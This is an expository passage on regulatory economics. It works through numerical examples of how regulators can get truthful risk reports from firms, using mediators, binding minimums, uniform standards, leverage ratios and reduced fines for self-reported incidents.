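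Doval and Skreta (2018), in *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, restate the principle for a regulator that can make promises about the current period but not about later ones. The firm truthfully and privately reports its type to a mechanism, which could be a trusted third party. The mechanism announces the current rule and a belief about the firm, such as a 70% chance that it is dangerous. The regulator learns only what is announced, and its later decisions must be the ones it would choose given that belief. Doval and Skreta prove that this format can reproduce any equilibrium outcome available to such a regulator. The designer therefore chooses how much the regulator learns as well as the rule.

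### A mediator without binding powers

Such filtering helps little if the regulator keeps full control of its decisions. Goltsman and colleagues studied a neutral mediator who hears the firm's report in private and recommends a stringency, which the regulator can ignore. They proved that the best possible mediator leaves the regulator with an expected loss of b(1 − b)/3. At b = 0.05 this is 0.0158, compared with 0.0159 when the firm reports directly to the regulator.

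One of the best schemes adds a little noise. At b = 0.05, the mediator recommends 0.95 for every risk above 0.986. Lower risks are divided into three ranges, with cut-offs at 0.529 and 0.857, and the mediator normally recommends the midpoint of the range the risk falls in. But about once in every 700 reports, it recommends 0.95 regardless of what the firm said. The few safer firms included this way lower the average risk among firms given 0.95, so the regulator is willing to follow the recommendation rather than impose something stricter. The riskiest firms can then disclose their risk and be treated slightly less strictly.

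Mediation is more useful when the firm's and regulator's interests differ more. At a bias of b = 0.25, where a single message from the firm conveys nothing, a mediator reduces the loss from 0.0833 to 0.0625. But for biases up to one eighth, the firm and the regulator can do just as well without a mediator by talking in two rounds and letting chance decide whether the second takes place.

### Binding the money but not the decision

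A government may be able to sign a contract to pay for information even if it cannot commit to how it will use it. Krishna and Morgan analyse this partial commitment, under which payments can induce full disclosure. In the common model, the regulator would pay a firm 2bθ for reporting a risk of θ, enough to compensate for the stricter rule that follows. But the average payment is b, or 0.05 at a bias of 0.05, which is three times the loss from relying on unpaid reports.

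Under the best contract at b = 0.05, the regulator pays the riskiest 23% of firms to reveal their risk exactly. It pays the others nothing, and they report one of three ranges, as they would in ordinary talk. Krishna and Morgan show that the share of firms worth paying never exceeds a quarter. A payment large enough to make one firm admit its risk would also tempt riskier firms to claim that lower risk, so the regulator has to pay those firms more too. The contract might also be hard to defend in public because it rewards firms for being dangerous.

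The regulator's expected loss under each arrangement, including any payments it makes, is as follows:

| Bias b | Talk alone | Mediator | Binding payments | Binding minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 | 0.0025 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 0.0159 | 0.0158 | 0.0125 | 0.0023 |
| 0.10 | 0.0308 | 0.0300 | 0.0247 | 0.0087 |
| 0.20 | 0.0608 | 0.0533 | 0.0499 | 0.0293 |
| 0.25 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 | 0.0606 | 0.0417 |

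Most of the benefit comes from binding the decision. If the regulator lets firms choose with no minimum, its loss is b², which is still lower than under the best contract with binding payments unless the bias is above 0.244. A regulator that has already bound its decision gains almost nothing from adding payments. At b = 0.05, they would reduce its loss by only about 0.00002.

### What a fixed rule misses

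The table leaves out anything the regulator might learn after it has fixed the rule. Suppose new research later moves the right stringency for every firm up or down by the same unpredictable amount. A regulator with discretion adjusts and still loses 0.0159 at b = 0.05. A regulator tied to its old schedule loses 0.0023 plus the variance of the news. Commitment is then better only if the standard deviation of the news is below about 0.12, on a scale where risk runs from 0 to 1. At b = 0.01 the threshold falls to 0.06, because talk already works well and a promise adds less. If the news will be public and the regulator can foresee what kind it will be, it can avoid much of this loss by writing its response into the schedule.

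Lawyers call this a choice between rules and standards. A *rule* in this sense states in advance exactly what firms must do, while a *standard* is a broad duty, such as taking due care, whose content the regulator settles after seeing how firms behave. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, compare the two for a regulator that knows the benefit of a precaution but not what it costs each firm. Their main example is the capital that banks must hold, and they assume every bank faces the same final requirement.

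Suppose the precaution is worth 10 to the public and costs a bank either 6 or 16. Under a rule, the regulator has to decide before seeing what banks do, so it should require the precaution only if it expects more than 60% of them to have the low cost. Under a standard, it can watch what banks do first. If there are many small banks, none can sway the final requirement alone, so their early choices give the regulator useful evidence about costs. But some banks will guess the requirement wrong and have to pay for changes later.

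A single large bank would exploit the same procedure. Suppose that adding the precaution later costs 5 more than building it in from the start. A low-cost bank that begins without it would then have to spend 11 to produce a benefit of 10, so a regulator that cares about total welfare would not require the change. The bank knows this and starts without the precaution. Kotowski and colleagues conclude that the regulator would do better here to announce a rule first. They assume that it would enforce the rule even against a high-cost bank, because officials who ignore their own rules face consequences. Standards work better than rules when changes are cheap and the regulator is very unsure about costs.

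Discretion can also discourage firms from investing at all. *Rule versus Discretion* (Montagnes and Wolton 2017) models a firm that decides whether to enter a new market before anyone knows how harmful its product will be. The firm has no private information about the harm, so a fixed rule helps only by making regulation predictable. The result depends on regulation not being able to go below zero. Suppose the product is equally likely to prove harmful or harmless, and the regulator would like to impose a burden of 6 if it is harmful and −2 (in effect, a reward for producing more) if it is harmless. With discretion, the regulator imposes 6 or 0, an average of 3. With a fixed rule, it can choose 2, the average of the burdens it wants. If the firm would earn 10 before regulation and must invest 7.5, it enters only under the rule.

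This advantage disappears when the regulator would impose some burden in either case. The firm is then uncertain only about how strict regulation will be. Montagnes and Wolton find that discretion can be better in that case, both for matching the rule to the harm and for encouraging investment.

A regulator can also choose something between a fixed rule and full discretion by deciding in advance how to limit its promise. Tangerås and Gick (2023), in *Contracting with endogenously incomplete commitment*, study escape clauses, which let an agent cancel a contract in circumstances named beforehand and wait for a new offer. They show that such a clause can help a principal that cannot write a separate contract for every type of agent. The clause makes the contracts fit the agents better but creates some inefficiency over time.

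Montagnes and Wolton suggest appointing an official who cares more about business than the government does. Such an official imposes nothing on a harmless product and still regulates a harmful one, though too lightly. The government generally prefers this to a fixed rule. In the common model, the appointment also improves disclosure, because a firm would tell the whole truth to an official who shared its bias. At b = 0.05, the public's loss would be 0.0025, almost as low as under the best binding minimum. But once the firm has invested or reported, the government will want to replace the official with a stricter one. The appointment therefore reassures firms only if the official is hard to dismiss, which Montagnes and Wolton offer as an argument for civil service protection.

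## Setting one standard for every firm

A regulator that cannot promise to ignore what a firm reveals may still be able to promise to treat all firms equally. That promise is easier to enforce because competitors will complain if one firm gets a laxer rule.

Regulators apply uniform rules in two ways. An agency may consult the whole industry, or watch how firms behave, and then choose a *common standard* that suits the average firm. Or it may set a *fixed requirement* that no report can change. What firms reveal still affects a common standard, but each firm has only a small influence on it. Firms have no reason to lie to influence a fixed requirement, but the regulator has to choose it without their information.

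### Diluting the gain from hiding

Heyes and Simons (2010), in *The Strategic Benefits of Uniform Environmental Standards*, study a regulator that must treat all firms alike but cannot commit to how strict it will be later. They focus on the ratchet effect, in which a firm wastes money on an inefficient technique to hide that it could comply cheaply. Because the common standard depends on the industry's average characteristics, one firm's concealment barely changes it and is less likely to be worth the money wasted.

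Suppose a plant could cut its emissions with a cheap filter, and can hide this from the regulator only by running an older process that costs an extra 2. If the regulator sets a standard for this plant alone, hiding the option saves the plant 12 in future compliance costs. If the regulator sets one standard for n plants of equal size, based on their average costs, hiding the option changes the standard by only 1/n as much and saves the plant 12/n.

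| Plants under the standard | Saving from hiding | Net gain from hiding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 10 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 12 | 1 | −1 |

With six plants, the plant gains nothing by hiding the filter, and with more than six it loses. But the plant's weight in the average matters more than the number of competitors. A plant that accounts for a quarter of the industry would save 3 by hiding the filter, so it would hide it even if it had a hundred small rivals.

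Dilution also fails if the plants act together. Suppose all twelve have the filter. Each loses 1 by hiding it alone, but if they all hide it, the standard stays lax and each gains 10. They would therefore like to agree to hide it, but each would then save 1 by breaking the agreement. Such an agreement may be easier to keep among a few large firms. Analysts have claimed that carmakers delayed US emission standards for several years in the 1970s by deliberately slowing innovation (Puller, 2006, *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*).

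Firms seem to have reason to fear standards set for them individually. In Sweden, local regulators negotiate limits on nitrogen oxide emissions with firms, and some firms also pay a national tax on each unit they emit. The tax gives firms that can cut emissions cheaply a reason to go below their limits, which reveals how low their costs are. *The informational value of environmental taxes* (Ambec and Coria, 2021) found that regulators updated taxed firms' limits more often than exempt firms' limits, and tightened them more. This fits the view that regulators use what firms reveal against them, though it does not measure how much firms hide in response.

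A regulator can also use the early choices of many small banks to set a common standard, and Kotowski and colleagues calculate the gain in an example, with numbers rescaled here. A precaution is worth 50 to the public and costs a bank either 10 or 100. Nobody knows what share of banks have the low cost, and every share is equally likely. Changing course later costs a bank 5. A regulator that has to decide in advance doesn't require the precaution, because its average cost of 55 exceeds its value of 50, so the public gains nothing.

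If the regulator waits, the low-cost banks take the precaution early and the high-cost banks do not. The regulator then requires it of every bank if more than 55% have taken it. The banks' early choices differ because each bank uses its own cost to estimate the other banks' costs, so a low-cost bank puts the chance of a strict requirement at about 70% and a high-cost bank at about 20%. The public gains 7.6 per bank on average, after allowing for the banks that guess wrong. This is a little over a third of the 20 it would gain if the regulator knew every bank's cost and could tailor the requirement.

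### When lying costs nothing

The plant in the example has to spend 2 to hide its filter. If it could simply deny having one, and the regulator believed it, it would still save 0.12 in an industry of 100 plants. Dilution shrinks the gain from lying but never removes it, so a common standard alone cannot make cheap talk truthful.

Setting one standard for every firm can even lead honest firms to exaggerate. Kawamura (2008), in *Communication for Public Goods*, studies a decision-maker who sets one policy for several people after each sends a message about the policy they want. In the common model's terms, the bias b is zero, so a single firm would tell the whole truth. Kawamura proves that with two or more firms, full truth-telling is never an equilibrium.

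Suppose there are ten firms, and the regulator sets the standard at the average of the risks it believes they have. A firm with a risk of 0.8 wants a stringency of 0.8. If it says so, it can expect a standard of only 0.53, because the other nine firms have an average risk of 0.5 and nine-tenths of the weight. It would therefore like to claim a risk of 1. A firm with a risk of 0.2 can expect 0.47 and would like to claim zero. Once the regulator allows for this, extreme reports convey less than moderate ones, and Kawamura finds that the quality of communication falls as the number of senders grows. (The temptation to overstate disappears if the standard is only a minimum, because a risky firm can then take extra precautions on its own.)

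A yes-or-no question still works. If the regulator asks each firm whether its risk is above 0.5, it can treat "yes" as 0.75 and "no" as 0.25. Firms can't exaggerate beyond these two answers. The answers reduce the regulator's uncertainty about each firm, measured by the variance, by three-quarters. Kawamura shows that yes-or-no answers can be informative in this setting with any number of senders.

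Such answers can also be informative at b = 0.25, a bias at which a regulator that sets an individual rule learns nothing from talk. In a large industry, a firm expects a common standard of about 0.5 whatever it says. It therefore answers "yes" if it wants a stringency above 0.5, which means that its risk is above about 0.75. The firm answers honestly because its answer moves the standard only slightly, and it wants that move to be toward the stringency it prefers.

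Other models also find that communication gets worse as more people take part. Morgan and Stocken (2008), in *Information Aggregation in Polls*, find that everyone may answer a small poll truthfully, but not a large one. In a large poll, moderates can remain truthful while extremists distort their answers. The policymaker may still learn everything from the poll as a whole, but has to correct for the distortion.

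The outlook is worse if each firm has a noisy clue about one shared danger. *Communication with Multiple Senders* (Chen, 2025) considers senders who agree with the decision-maker in some circumstances but not in others. Suppose everyone wants a strict rule if a technology is very dangerous and nobody wants one if it is harmless, but only the regulator wants one if the danger is moderate. A firm's answer matters only if the other firms' answers leave the regulator close to changing its mind. In Chen's example, when there are many firms, being that close implies that the danger is not high. Each firm therefore opposes the strict rule whatever its own clue suggests, and its answer conveys almost nothing. Even with an unlimited number of firms, the regulator cannot fully learn how dangerous the technology is.

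Chen shows that commitment would solve this problem, because the decision-maker could reach its best outcome by promising to choose at random between two voting rules. One rule gives the right decision if everyone answers truthfully, and the other makes each answer matter when the sender benefits from telling the truth.

### When a firm wants a stricter rule

A common standard can give a firm a reason to reveal that safety is cheap. If the firm can comply more cheaply than its rivals, a stricter standard raises their costs by more than its own. In the filter example with three plants, hiding the filter is worth 2 to the plant. The plant does better to reveal it if a stricter standard would shift more than 2 of profit from its rivals to itself.

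Puller models this effect with a regulator that announces a standard, observes how much firms innovate, and revises the standard before they compete for customers. Because the regulator can see the innovation, a firm that wants a lax standard has to forgo the cleaner technology rather than conceal it. Innovating benefits a firm by cutting its own compliance costs and raising its rivals'. But the firm must also pay for the research, face a stricter standard itself, and perhaps see its rivals copy the technology.

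Puller calculated the results for a monopoly and for two identical competitors:

| Market | Can the regulator commit? | Cut in pollution per unit | Innovation | Share of possible welfare gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | Yes | 90% | 0.12 | 98% |
| Monopoly | No | 77% | 0.00 | 83% |
| Two firms | Yes | 98% | 0.10 | 100% |
| Two firms | No | 97% | 0.08 | 99% |

If the regulator does not commit, the monopolist does not innovate at all, because innovation would bring a stricter standard and it has no rival that the standard would hurt. With two firms, neither can safely avoid innovating, since the other could innovate and raise its costs. Competition therefore provides most of the incentive to innovate that a binding promise would. Where one firm's basic compliance costs are roughly two to three times the other's, the lower-cost firm innovates more when the regulator keeps its discretion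 than when it commits. Part of the reason is that a strict enough standard can drive the other firm out of the market.

The effect depends on whether firms can keep the benefits of their research. With two firms and no commitment, innovation falls from 0.08 to 0.04 if 40% of each firm's technology leaks to its rival, and to zero if 80% leaks. Puller warns that the results are sensitive to the cost and demand functions used, so they show that the effect can be large rather than that it usually is.

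Several companies have behaved in this way. Whirlpool invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for stricter energy standards, which annoyed its competitor Maytag. DuPont, which had kept quiet about PFOA, was a leading developer of alternatives to CFCs, which damage the ozone layer. It planned to stop making CFCs ahead of schedule, and some analysts claim it hoped this would speed up regulation and hurt rivals that had no alternatives.

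A firm with this motive may not disclose everything. In June 1991 the oil company Unocal showed the California Air Resources Board research suggesting that refiners could make cleaner petrol fairly cheaply. That November the board adopted standards that overlapped with critical parts of a patent Unocal had applied for. Unocal had not told the board about its application, and announced the patent only in 1995. Courts later ruled that Unocal could collect 5.75 cents a gallon from refiners that infringed the patent.

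Competitive advantage also gives a firm more reason to reveal a cheap precaution than to reveal a danger. If a firm admits that its product is unusually risky, regulators may impose a stricter standard on the whole industry, but that firm will often find the standard hardest to meet.

### Lobbying for a rule that everyone shares

Firms also lobby regulators to weaken rules. Friedman and Heinle (2016), in *Lobbying and uniform disclosure regulation*, argue that a uniform rule reduces this lobbying because each firm would rather leave it to others.

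Their model has two companies whose managers or controlling shareholders can divert money from the other investors. The regulator sets the strictness of the disclosure rules, measured as the probability that they prevent the diversion. Before it decides, the insiders at each company can lobby for a weaker rule. The regulator also bears a cost, k, for treating the companies differently. At k = 0 it tailors the rule freely, and as k grows without limit the rule becomes fully uniform. The insiders' best lobbying effort is

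B = (D/c) × (1 + k)/(1 + 2k)

where D is the amount they could divert and c measures how costly lobbying is for them. The last fraction falls from 1 to ½ as the rule becomes uniform, so each company's lobbying halves. Under a uniform rule, half the effect of any lobbying goes to the other company.

Suppose the insiders at one company could divert 0.4 and those at the other 0.6, c is 2, and other investors lose twice what the insiders gain. The regulator's choices are then:

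| Arrangement | Strictness for the company with less to divert | Strictness for the company with more to divert |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored rules, no lobbying | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Tailored rules, with lobbying | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Uniform rule, with lobbying | 0.375 | 0.375 |

A uniform rule is stricter for both companies, even though the regulator can no longer tell them apart. If lobbying were five times as costly, the tailored rules would be 0.36 and 0.54 and the uniform rule would be 0.475, which is looser for the worse company. Friedman and Heinle conclude that full uniformity is best when companies are similar or lobbying is easy. Full uniformity is best with the figures in the table, but some tailoring would be better if the two amounts were 0.2 and 0.8.

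The firms in this model have no information hidden from the regulator, so the benefit comes from less lobbying pressure rather than more honest reports. Free riding could also reduce useful submissions. A firm that pays for a study showing that the common standard is badly designed bears the whole cost and shares the benefit with its competitors. Friedman and Heinle also assume that their two firms cannot lobby together. A trade association that spread the cost among its members would weaken the effect.

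### A minimum that ignores reported risk

A fixed requirement can make firms' reports more truthful even though it doesn't depend on what they report. The best-known argument for this concerns bank capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. Under the international rules known as Basel II, the capital a bank needed depended partly on the risk it reported, which gave it a reason to understate that risk. A *leverage ratio* requirement instead sets a minimum amount of capital relative to total assets, whatever risk the bank reports. Blum (2007), in *Why 'Basel II' May Need a Leverage Ratio Restriction*, shows that adding one may be necessary to make banks report truthfully if supervisors have limited ability to identify or punish dishonest ones.

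The argument relies on limited liability. If a bank fails, its shareholders lose their capital, and depositors or the state bear any further loss. This protection is worth more to shareholders when the bank is risky and has little capital. Economists compare it to a *put option*, the right to sell something at a fixed price however far its value has fallen. A leverage ratio makes the option less valuable by forcing shareholders to put more of their own money at risk, so they gain less by understating the bank's risk. It also leaves the bank with more net worth, so the supervisor can collect a larger fine if it discovers the understatement.

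A hypothetical bank with assets of 100 needs capital of 2 if it reports that it is safe and 8 if it reports that it is risky. It is in fact risky, with a one in ten chance of losing 10, which would wipe out its capital in either case. Its shareholders' expected loss is 0.8 if the bank tells the truth and 0.2 if it lies, so lying gains them 0.6. If the bank survives, the supervisor has a one in five chance of discovering the lie and can then confiscate all its capital. With capital of 2, the expected penalty is 0.36, which is less than the gain from lying, so the bank lies.

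Now suppose every bank must hold at least 3. Shareholders then gain only 0.5 from lying, down from 0.6, and the expected penalty rises from 0.36 to 0.54, so the bank tells the truth and holds 8. Both changes are needed in this example, because either one alone would leave the gain larger than the penalty.

The minimum works here because it is combined with a rule that still depends on reports. If the regulator required 8 of every bank, no bank would have a reason to lie, but safe banks would hold four times as much capital as they needed. A minimum of 3 costs them less, but it weakens their reason to stay safe. A bank that already has to hold 3 can take on more risk without raising more capital, up to the level at which the risk-based rule would also require 3.

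Basel III, the later version of the international rules, added a minimum leverage ratio of 3% to the risk-based requirements. The Cato Institute, an American think tank, argues that banks dislike the ratio because it is harder to game than rules based on risk weights or banks' own models. The institute would prefer regulators to rely less on risk-based measures, whereas Blum argues that a leverage ratio can make risk reports more reliable.

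### What misfit costs

A rule that suits the average firm will be too strict for some firms and too lax for others. In the common model, the best fixed requirement is a stringency of 0.5, which gives the regulator an expected loss of 0.0833 per firm. At b = 0.05, this is about five times the 0.0159 it would lose by listening to each firm and setting individual rules. Once b reaches 0.25, the fixed requirement does no worse than listening to each firm.

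A regulator that can commit to a fixed requirement may also be able to commit to a binding minimum. In the common model, the minimum does better than the fixed requirement when b is below 0.5. The stronger reasons for uniformity therefore lie outside that model, in lobbying, weak penalties and promises that a regulator can keep to a whole industry but not to a single firm. *The Ambiguous Case for Letting Regulators Tailor Standards* (Heyes, 2000) finds that equal treatment is definitely desirable in some settings, definitely undesirable in others, and unclear in its merits in others still.

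Consulting the industry before setting a common standard may not help much. Even if every firm revealed its exact risk, the regulator would still have to apply the average to all of them. With n firms whose risks are unrelated, the expected loss per firm is

(1/12) × (1 − 1/n)

which is 0.0417 for two firms, 0.0694 for six and 0.0750 for ten. In the filter example, a plant stops gaining from concealment once there are six plants. But if the plants' risks are unrelated, complete honesty from all six reduces the regulator's loss by only a sixth. Adding more firms makes each one more willing to reveal what it knows and makes the information less useful.

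The information is more useful if firms' risks have a common cause, such as a solvent they all use. The average then reveals something about every firm, as in Kotowski and colleagues' example of banks. In a large industry that reported honestly, the only loss from a common standard would be the part of the variance in risk that differs between firms. At b = 0.05, a common standard would do better than separate talks with each firm only if more than four-fifths of the variance were common to all of them.

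## Fines that depend on whether an incident was reported

Standards, whether uniform or tailored, govern what a firm does from now on, but after an incident the regulator has to decide how much to fine the firm. Suppose the fine for a chemical leak is $100 million whether the company reports the leak or an inspector finds it, and inspectors find one leak in five. Under this uniform fine, keeping quiet lowers the company's expected fine from $100 million to $20 million, so it doesn't report the leak. The usual remedy is a report-contingent rule, which sets a lower fine for incidents that firms report themselves.

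### How large the discount must be

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out the size of the discount, and they note that Malik (1993) analysed self-reporting independently. Let r be the fine on a reported incident, F the fine on an incident that the firm hid, and p the chance that the regulator detects a hidden incident. The firm compares a certain payment of r with an expected payment of pF, so it reports if

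r ≤ pF

With F at $100 million and p at 0.2, the fine on a reported leak can be at most $20 million, a discount of at least 80%. A 50% discount would produce no reports. Kaplow and Shavell think real discounts are often too small, because regulators take only a modest amount off the fine even where firms have a good chance of escaping detection.

A discount of 80% sounds like an invitation to carelessness. But if r is equal to pF or just below it, firms have almost the same reason to prevent leaks as before, because they already expected to pay only $20 million for each one. Suppose a better valve would lower the chance of a leak by ten percentage points. It saves the firm $2 million in expected fines with or without the discount. (Kaplow and Shavell's main model concerns deliberate acts, but they show that the argument also works for accidents.)

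Reporting leaves the regulator with fewer firms to inspect. If 200 of 1,000 plants have a leak, a regulator without reports must inspect 200 plants at random to find a fifth of the leaks. With reports, it inspects a fifth of the 800 plants that reported nothing, or 160. Firms that dislike risk also gain, because a fine they can plan for replaces the risk of a $100 million fine. Setting r far below pF would be wasteful, because the regulator could inspect less often and still receive every report.

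Handling reports also costs money. Suppose an unreported incident is inspected and fined with probability p, an inspection costs c, and collecting a fine costs d. Reporting then saves pc − (1 − p)d per incident. At p = 0.2, it saves money only if an inspection costs more than four times as much as collecting a fine. Kaplow and Shavell give the cost of handling reports as one reason why nobody expects drivers to report their own illegal left turns.

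When incidents differ in severity, a firm may admit to a minor one to hide a major one. Suppose a firm can pay at most $100 million in total, and the fine is $20 million for reporting a major leak and $5 million for reporting a minor one. A firm that reports a major leak as minor pays $5 million and risks another $95 million. To deter this, the regulator has to inspect 15/95, or about 16%, of the firms that report minor leaks, along with 20% of those that report nothing. It doesn't need to inspect firms that report a major leak.

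### When exposure costs more than the fine

A leak that becomes public can also cost a company customers and bring lawsuits. DuPont's managers named corporate image and liability, not fines, as the deciding issue in 1984. If exposure costs the firm L however it comes about, reporting costs r + L and hiding costs p(F + L) on average. The firm then reports only if

r ≤ pF − (1 − p)L

With L at $50 million and p at 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.2F − $40 million, so F must reach $200 million before the firm will report, even if the regulator doesn't fine reported leaks. If inspectors found two leaks in five, $75 million would be enough. If they found only one in ten, F would have to be $450 million, which might be more than the firm could pay.

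Confidential reports would reverse the effect, because only a firm that hid a leak would risk exposure. The condition would become r ≤ p(F + L). With F at $100 million, the firm would pay up to $30 million to report in confidence, but would have to receive $20 million to report in public. However, people living near the plant would learn nothing from a confidential report. A lower F would also be enough to sustain public reporting if customers punished a cover-up more severely than a leak. If discovery by an inspector cost the firm $100 million and a voluntary report only $50 million, the necessary F would fall from $200 million to $150 million.

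### Inspecting firms that have nothing to report

These calculations assume that the regulator has committed to inspecting one silent firm in five. Without that commitment, it would stop inspecting if inspections found nothing. Firms would then start hiding leaks, which would make inspections worthwhile again.

The equilibrium lies in between, with some firms hiding incidents and the regulator inspecting some of the silent ones. Let q be the share of firms that have an incident and h the share of those firms that hide it. An inspection costs k, and catching a hidden incident is worth G to the regulator. The regulator is willing to inspect some silent firms and leave others alone only if the expected gain from an inspection equals its cost:

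qh / (1 − q + qh) = k/G

The left-hand side is the chance that a silent firm is hiding something. Solving for h gives

h = [(1 − q)/q] × [k/(G − k)]

If 20% of firms have incidents and an inspection costs the regulator a tenth of what it gains by catching a hidden incident, the share of incidents that firms hide, h, is 4 × 1/9, or about 44%. Firms must also be indifferent between reporting and hiding, so the fine for a reported incident, r, must equal the inspection rate, p, times the fine for a hidden incident that is caught, F. The regulator therefore inspects a share r/F of the firms that report nothing. If r is $10 million and F is $100 million, it inspects one in ten of them.

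If F rose to $200 million, the regulator would reduce its inspections to one silent firm in twenty, and firms would still hide 44% of incidents. (If the regulator counted the fine as part of its gain, a higher fine would make inspection more worthwhile and firms would hide fewer incidents, but the regulator would also have a financial interest in finding offences.) A firm with an incident expects to pay r whether it reports or hides, so r alone determines how hard firms try to prevent incidents.

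Concealment is worse where incidents are rare:

| Firms with an incident | Incidents hidden if k/G = 0.1 | Incidents hidden if k/G = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11% | 1% |
| 20% | 44% | 4% |
| 10% | 100% | 9% |

If only one firm in ten has an incident and an inspection costs a tenth of the gain from catching one, inspecting silent firms is barely worthwhile even when nobody reports, because so few of them are hiding anything. This is less of a problem when the rare incidents are very harmful, because catching one is then worth far more than the inspection costs.

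Gerlach (2013), in *Self-Reporting, Investigation, and Evidentiary Standards*, analyses an authority that cannot commit to how hard it will investigate. He finds that all violators report only if the authority offers a full amnesty. In the example, all firms report if r is zero, because they then have nothing to lose by reporting, even if inspections stop. But they also expect to pay nothing for causing an incident. Gerlach finds that self-reporting schemes are inefficient when the act does a lot of harm.

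A legislature could restore the commitment by requiring a fixed number of random inspections each year. Most would find nothing, and a budget office would probably call them wasteful. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, compare the necessary readiness to a peacetime army and argue that people who praise the savings from self-reporting tend to leave out this cost.

### Cleaning up sooner

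The main benefit of reporting may be more clean-up rather than lower inspection costs. Innes (1999) points out that firms that report always clean up, whereas without self-reporting, firms clean up only if the regulator catches them. Suppose a prompt clean-up costs $2 million and prevents $6 million of harm, for a net gain of $4 million. If inspectors find one leak in five, the public loses that gain on the other four, an average loss of $3.2 million per leak. A gain of this size could justify a full amnesty for firms that report if fines did little to prevent leaks anyway.

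Similar reasoning applies to violations that continue until somebody stops them. In *Truth or Consequences?*, Livernois and McKenna (1996) extend a standard model of pollution control to include self-reporting and the power to enforce compliance. They find that, under plausible conditions, lower fines for noncompliance increase compliance. They offer this to explain why so many firms meet emission standards even though expected penalties are low.

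### Fines that discourage firms from looking

A firm can report only the violations it knows about. The Coors Brewing Company paid for a costly environmental review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, and found that spilled beer was producing illegal ethanol emissions. It disclosed the results, and the state sought more than $1 million in fines. According to Pfaff and Sanchirico, the state would never have known about the violations otherwise. Other companies could conclude that they would be better off not checking for violations.

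Pfaff and Sanchirico model this as a two-step choice. A firm first decides whether to investigate a possible fault, and can fix the fault only if it has investigated. Investigation leaves behind documents and witnesses, which make the regulator more likely to detect a fault that the firm does not fix. In their numerical example, the chance of detection is 30% if the firm has investigated and 15% if it has not.

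Suppose a fault causes harm of 10. To make a firm that knows about the fault weigh the full harm, the regulator sets the fine at 33.3, so that the expected fine is 0.3 × 33.3 = 10. But a firm that has not looked expects to pay only 0.15 × 33.3 = 5. Suppose also that the fault is equally likely to cost 4 or 12 to fix, and the firm can find out which only by investigating. Before the cost of the investigation itself, the gains from looking are:

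| What the firm finds | What it does | Public's gain from looking | Firm's gain from looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fault that costs 4 to fix | Fixes it | 6 | 1 |
| A fault that costs 12 to fix | Leaves it | 0 | −5 |
| Average | | 3 | −2 |

The public would pay up to 3 for the investigation, but the firm would refuse it even if it were free. This is partly because documenting a fault that is too expensive to fix makes it easier to detect. The firm also gains too little from fixing the cheap fault, which saves it an expected fine of only 5 when the harm is 10. A negligence rule, which fines only faults that were worth fixing, removes the loss of 5 in the second row. The firm's average gain then rises to 0.5, still far below 3.

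The threat of inspection is more credible when firms don't know about all their incidents, because some firms that report nothing will then have incidents to find. In the earlier example, where 20% of firms had incidents, inspections would pay for themselves if firms were unaware of 44% of those incidents, even if they reported all the rest. But a regulator that relies on this must again find the unreported incidents itself.

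### A duty to test, or credit for having looked

A regulator could respond by requiring firms to investigate and fining them more heavily if they do not. In the example, it would fine a firm 66.7 for a fault if the firm had not looked and 33.3 if it had. Both firms would expect to pay 10, and the firm's gain from looking would match the public's in each row of the table. Pfaff and Sanchirico use this as their benchmark, but doubt that a regulator could observe how hard a firm had looked. Their model also assumes that an investigation always finds the fault, whereas a real company could meet a duty to test with a study unlikely to find anything.

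Another response is to charge a lower fine for disclosed faults, since a firm that can prove a fault must have investigated it. The regulator could charge 10 for a fault the firm discloses and 66.7 for one the regulator finds itself. A firm that has investigated and stays silent about a fault expects to pay 0.3 × 66.7 = 20, so it discloses. A firm that has not investigated expects to pay 10, the same as the fine for disclosure, so investigating no longer raises its expected fine.

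This requires a larger discount than Kaplow and Shavell's condition. A firm that already knows about the fault would report it for any fine up to 20. But if the regulator charged 20, a firm that had not yet looked would again prefer not to look, because its expected cost would then be only 10. To encourage investigation, the regulator must base the discount on the lower chance of catching a firm that has not looked.

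The value of reducing fines for disclosure also depends on whether firms disclose their serious violations. Pfaff and Sanchirico warn that a firm might report minor violations to draw attention away from serious ones. EPA's audit policy, introduced in December 1995, gives some evidence on whether this happens. EPA waives the part of the fine that reflects a violation's gravity if the firm found the violation through systematic auditing, disclosed it within 10 days and corrected it within 60. Without systematic auditing, EPA reduces that part by 75%. By Kaplow and Shavell's condition, this is enough to make reporting worthwhile only if EPA would otherwise have caught at least a quarter of such violations.

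Friesen (2000), in *Creating Incentives for Industry Self-Policing*, reports that 84% of the violations disclosed under the policy were administrative, such as failures in monitoring or record-keeping. In one of the largest settlements, EPA waived $2.38 million in penalties for the telephone company GTE, which had disclosed 600 violations, mostly failures to tell local authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) compared disclosed violations with those that EPA found through ordinary enforcement, and concluded that the typical disclosed violation was relatively minor and less likely to involve emissions. The policy excludes violations that cause serious harm, so this does not prove that firms were hiding worse ones. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* found that firms which disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves went on to improve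 their compliance, though such firms may have been unusually willing to improve.

Pfaff and Sanchirico propose two other ways to reward investigation without observing it. One is for the regulator to charge less when a firm's own documents helped reveal the fault, because firms that have investigated are more likely to have such documents. Suppose documents contribute to 70% of detections at firms that have investigated and 20% at firms that have not. If the fine is 13.3 when documents contributed and 80 when they did not, both kinds of firm face an expected fine of 10. (Pfaff and Sanchirico print the lower fine as one-third of the harm, but their calculations work only with four-thirds.) A company might respond by filling its files with superficial audits.

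Their other proposal is an extra penalty for faults that the firm would have fixed had it known about them. In the example, the regulator would raise the fine on the cheap fault from 33.3 to 100. A firm that looked would fix the fault for 4 and never pay the fine, while a firm that did not look would expect to pay 15. Looking would therefore gain the firm 11 on the cheap fault and lose it 5 on the expensive one, for an average gain of 3, the same as the public's. Criminal law usually does the reverse and punishes a firm more severely if it knew about the fault. The regulator would also need to know what each fault costs to fix.

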